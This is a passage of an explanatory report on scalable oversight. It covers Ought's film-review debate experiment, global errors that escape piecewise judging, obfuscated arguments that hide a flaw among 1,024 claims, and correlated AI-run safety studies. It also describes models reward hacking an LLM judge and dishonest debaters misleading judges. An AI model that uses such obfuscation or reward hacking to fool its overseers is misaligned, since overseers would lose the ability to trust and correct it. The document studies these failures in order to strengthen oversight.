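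The experiment covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps, so the result depended on how Ought combined their estimates. With the settings that worked best in hindsight, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and one of the false ones. Ought also looked at a more ordinary rule, which passed a step if roughly three-quarters of its judges thought it more likely than not. That rule accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones, so its results were correct for 28 of the 49 arguments (57%), compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

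One false claim was that a film is about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", by which the critic meant immature adults. Remarks throughout the review make the characters' age clear, and one is a college graduate, but the second expert couldn't fit this evidence into a short quotation.

Ought describes such cases as ones where the quotation makes the claim more than 60% likely and the whole review makes it less than 10% likely. Ten weak hints could account for that change. If each independently cut the odds by 23%, together they would lower the odds from 1.5 to 0.11, and the probability from 60% to just under 10%. A judge who saw only one hint would go from 60% to 54%.

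In eight of the nine cases where judges accepted a false claim, they also overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One such claim was that a critic was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The critic was glad that the film was spreading because of its artistic treatment of history, not its political statement. The second expert probably understood this but could reply only with quotations, which can't show that something is absent. Ought suggested letting experts explain the problem in their own words.

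True claims failed for a similar reason. One review describes at length how a decent woman puts up with rudeness until she snaps. The paragraph as a whole makes clear that the critic likes the film, but no single sentence does.

This experiment was small and exploratory, and some of its nine "false" claims turned out not to be clearly false. It also put an unusually tight limit on what the expert could tell the judge. Still, it shows that an expert who has read everything isn't enough if they have no way to explain what the parts mean together.

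### Why training could leave global errors behind

A reviewer who misses an error affects one document. In scalable oversight, the reviewers' judgments also shape the model that writes the next one. This leads to an argument that such oversight could hide global errors systematically:

1. The output is too large for one person to judge, so people judge parts of it or short reports about parts.
2. Some flawed outputs consist of parts that would each pass.
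3. The person who combines the judgments doesn't receive the details that would reveal the conflict.
4. The flawed output therefore gets as much approval as a sound one.
5. Training makes approved outputs more common, so it removes the errors that judges penalise and leaves the rest.

Suppose a model's reports contain 100 errors, of which 90 are local and 10 are global. If training removes 95% of the local errors and none of the global ones, 14.5 errors remain on average, and 69% of them are global. A reviewer who checks these improved reports in pieces will find very few errors and may trust them too much.

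Training could even add global errors. The judge of each section might prefer a report that promises every department the money it asked for to one that stays within the budget of 4 million. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that when a model trains to satisfy human judges, its remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people don't notice.

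The premise about missing details is the easiest to dispute. It is true when judges return only a mark for each section, but in amplification the person can ask how much each section spends, and in debate both debaters can read the whole report. For these methods, the argument shows only that a global error survives if nobody asks the right question or finds the conflict.

Training on parts may also improve the whole. Christiano and colleagues point out that the model being trained doesn't have to copy the way the human expert divided a problem and may learn to treat the problem as a whole. A model that learns to plan its reports might contradict itself less often, even if nobody rewards it for consistency. But training wouldn't guarantee this, and judges who look only at the parts couldn't confirm it.

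### A flaw that nobody can locate

Debate also has trouble with another kind of long argument. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates in which people argued about physics problems before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could tell which step was at fault. Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*.

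They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but that test doesn't reveal the factors. A dishonest debater could pick a number X and claim the following:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

At least one of these is false. To know which, the honest debater would need to know something about the factors, and finding them would take far more computation than the debater can do.

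The same trick works in pure logic. To defend a false statement F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and claims "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The debater can split each claim again in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false. A judge who checks 20 at random has about a 2% chance of finding it.

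The false claim is technically a local error, because someone with enough computing power could recognise it without seeing the others. The debaters can't tell which claim is false, but they know that the claims can't all be true. A judge who looks at one claim at a time can't use that knowledge, because the honest debater can say only that each claim has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false. Every claim would pass Ought's test with about 99.9% confidence. If a judge multiplied the 1,024 probabilities as if they were independent, the argument would seem 37% likely to be right, when its true chance is zero.

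The judge also can't reject every argument of this length, because a sound argument may need hundreds of steps too. A dishonest opponent can then say that one of them is probably wrong. In both cases the judge sees a long argument in which nearly every step holds up, and two debaters who disagree about whether it has a flaw. In one of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano examined, the largest disagreement over any single step was between about 100% and 96%.

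A proof assistant avoids this problem because it checks every step. People can't do that with an enormous argument, which was the reason for using debate. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges might be able to trust only arguments that are small enough to search for a single flaw, or so robust that a few flaws wouldn't matter. They expected the problem to limit amplification too, since the human might divide a question into sub-questions that the model can't answer.

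### Ten sound studies and one wrong conclusion

Even if judges assess every part correctly, they can reach the wrong conclusion by combining the parts badly. Bowkis and colleagues describe this risk in a plan to let AI agents do much of the research on whether the next, more capable model is safe to use. The agents' studies would feed into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new model isn't secretly pursuing aims of its own.

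In one example, an agent writes ten papers that each give some evidence of safety. If the papers all rely on the same theory of what drives an AI model's behaviour, and that theory is wrong, they may all be wrong.

To see how much this matters, suppose that each of ten studies has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten do so is

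0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001,

or about one in ten million. Now suppose that half of each study's error comes from one shared assumption. There is then a 10% chance that the assumption fails and all ten studies are wrong, so they all clear the dangerous model at least one time in ten. That is about a million times as often, although each study is exactly as reliable as before.

The shared part doesn't have to be large:

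| Chance that the shared assumption fails | Chance that each study is wrong | Chance that all ten are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | about 1 in 10 million |
| 0.2% | 20% | about 1 in 500 |
| 2% | 20% | about 1 in 50 |
| 10% | 20% | about 1 in 10 |

The effect on the final assessment is just as large. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before any studies, and the studies always clear a safe model. One favourable study lowers the risk to 2.2%, and ten independent ones lower it to about 1 in 88 million. But with the 10% chance of a shared failure, ten favourable studies lower it only to 1.1%, about half the risk that remained after one.

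A reviewer who checks a single study can correctly report that it has a 20% chance of error. If ten such reports contain nothing else, they can't show whether the studies share an assumption. Reviewers could also list each study's assumptions, which would help them spot shared ones they recognise, such as a common measuring technique. But they may all leave out a belief that everyone in the field takes for granted.

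Comparing the studies in pairs would catch some of these links. With the 10% shared failure, any two studies would both be wrong about 11% of the time, compared with 4% if they were independent. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that a group of studies can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. Here is a way that could happen with three studies, each of which is wrong 20% of the time:

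| Number of studies that are wrong | Probability if independent | Probability if linked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51.2% | 48% |
| Exactly one, each equally likely | 38.4% | 48% |
| Exactly two | 9.6% | 0% |
| All three | 0.8% | 4% |

In the linked case, each study is wrong 20% of the time, 16% by itself and 4% together with the other two. Any two are both wrong 4% of the time, the same rate as for independent studies (0.2 × 0.2), so the studies look independent when compared in pairs. But whenever two are wrong, the third is too, and all three are wrong together five times as often as independent studies would be. The budget had the same structure, since no two of its statements conflicted.

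Human research has this problem too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse when AI agents do the work. Copies of one model share their training and probably many of their mistakes, and they can produce far more studies than people can compare. An assessment could rely on a few key studies instead, but then someone has to trust the agent's choice of studies. Safety engineers sometimes draw a network showing how pieces of evidence depend on one another, but it can't include links that nobody has thought of.

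The paper presents an argument without measurements, and the 10% shared failure above is an invented figure, so the paper doesn't establish how correlated real safety studies are. It does show that the degree of correlation matters more than the number of studies.

### What debaters can put in front of the judge

Supporters of debate can reply that a debater doesn't have to accept the way a document is divided. If section 3 of a contract grants a right and section 30 removes it, an honest debater can quote both clauses so that the judge can recognise the contradiction. For the budget, the debater would need to quote four short passages and add up the figures.

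Barnes and Christiano changed the rules of debate partly to make such replies possible. In an earlier version, a dishonest debater could make several true claims that were misleading together. The honest debater had to choose one claim to dispute, but all of them were true. The retelling in which Amy's outing seems to provoke Mike's violence would have been hard to challenge under that rule. Barnes and Christiano also let debaters dispute which answer the claims support when taken together.

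They also introduced cross-examination. The system saves a copy of a debater at the moment it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy has no record of which part of the argument the debate moved on to, so it can't tailor its answers to that part. If "natural number" includes zero in one answer and excludes it in another, the opponent can show the judge both answers.

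These rules let the judge see more than one part, but a debater still has to find the conflict. Even the agents that read Fukui's documents in full missed some of the planted contradictions. A debater trained to win might search harder. Ought's experts also found that short quotations don't help much with an omission or with ten scattered hints.

### Protocols that don't require finding the flaw

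Later work has tried to make debate practical for debaters with limited computing power. The theory behind the 2018 proposal assumed the honest side could take an exponential number of steps. For a problem of size 100, that could mean 2¹⁰⁰ steps, more than any computer could carry out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number, such as 100² = 10,000, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. The protocols also work for AI systems whose outputs are partly random.

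But an argument that a person can judge may be far longer than the computation that gave the AI its answer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that a debate would then have to explore only part of that argument, and that natural ways of doing this by dividing the problem are again vulnerable to obfuscated arguments.

*Prover-estimator debate*, a 2025 protocol, removes the need to name the false step. A prover model divides a claim into sub-claims, and an estimator model gives each one a probability. The prover then picks a sub-claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

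In the earlier example with the claims "A" and "A implies F", the estimator can give A a probability of 50%, and "A implies F" a probability of zero given that A is true. The chance that both hold is then 0.5 × 0 = 0, so the argument for F fails, although the estimator doesn't know which claim is false. If the prover doesn't know which one is false either, it can't show that the 50% is wrong. The estimates can therefore contain information about the claims jointly that separate verdicts would lose.

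The protocol protects the judge from obfuscated arguments better than it protects an honest prover whose argument is unstable. Its guarantee for honest provers covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions survive small errors in the estimates. A sound argument with 1,000 necessary steps may not be stable. If the estimator gives each step a 99.9% probability of being correct and treats the steps as independent, the conclusion gets a probability of only about 37%.

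It also doesn't settle how to combine correlated studies. About a year later, Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, wrote that existing protocols still don't handle correlated uncertainty satisfactorily. An estimator can give one study a probability that depends on another, but it has to know or learn how the two are related.

### Which replies have been tried on planted errors

The evidence that debate helps comes mostly from problems with known answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers trained models on mathematics problems with rewards from an LLM judge. When they trained a single model, the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers soon peaked and fell. Training with debate reduced this problem. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), found that weak judges did better on code, logic and mathematics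 after hearing a debate than after hearing one adviser, as long as the judges were capable enough.

Results for prover-estimator debate are less encouraging. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou trained language models to use the protocol on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers, which they describe as its first complete test. They report misaligned incentives even though their rewards closely matched the theory's assumptions.

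These studies measure whether a judge or model reaches the right answer to a set problem. A model could do well on them and still write a report whose sections conflict. Ought's experiment comes closer to testing for this kind of flaw, because its experts deliberately argued for false claims, some of which only the whole review could refute. Letting an opponent quote the text was often not enough in that experiment.

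The remaining reply is that decomposition only has to work better than the alternative, which for a very large task may be a tired person's guess or no check at all. Bowkis and colleagues accept this for separate judgments and say that dividing a task is useful as long as its parts are easier to judge than the whole. In the example with 100 errors, 14.5 errors are better than 100, and ten correlated studies are still slightly better than one. The danger is reporting a risk as 1 in 88 million when it is really 1.1%.

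Two experiments have tested this reply on planted global errors, with opposite results. Dividing the work did much worse than reading the whole in Fukui's experiment, but one system that divided the work did much better in the test with 700 memos. Neither experiment trained a model on the resulting judgments, so they don't show what happens to global errors over many rounds of training.

Bowkis and colleagues propose a more direct test. One team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another would try to catch them with AI assistance, using several review procedures. To cover the ten-study case, the test would have to include some mistaken assumptions that many papers share, even though each paper's own reasoning is sound.
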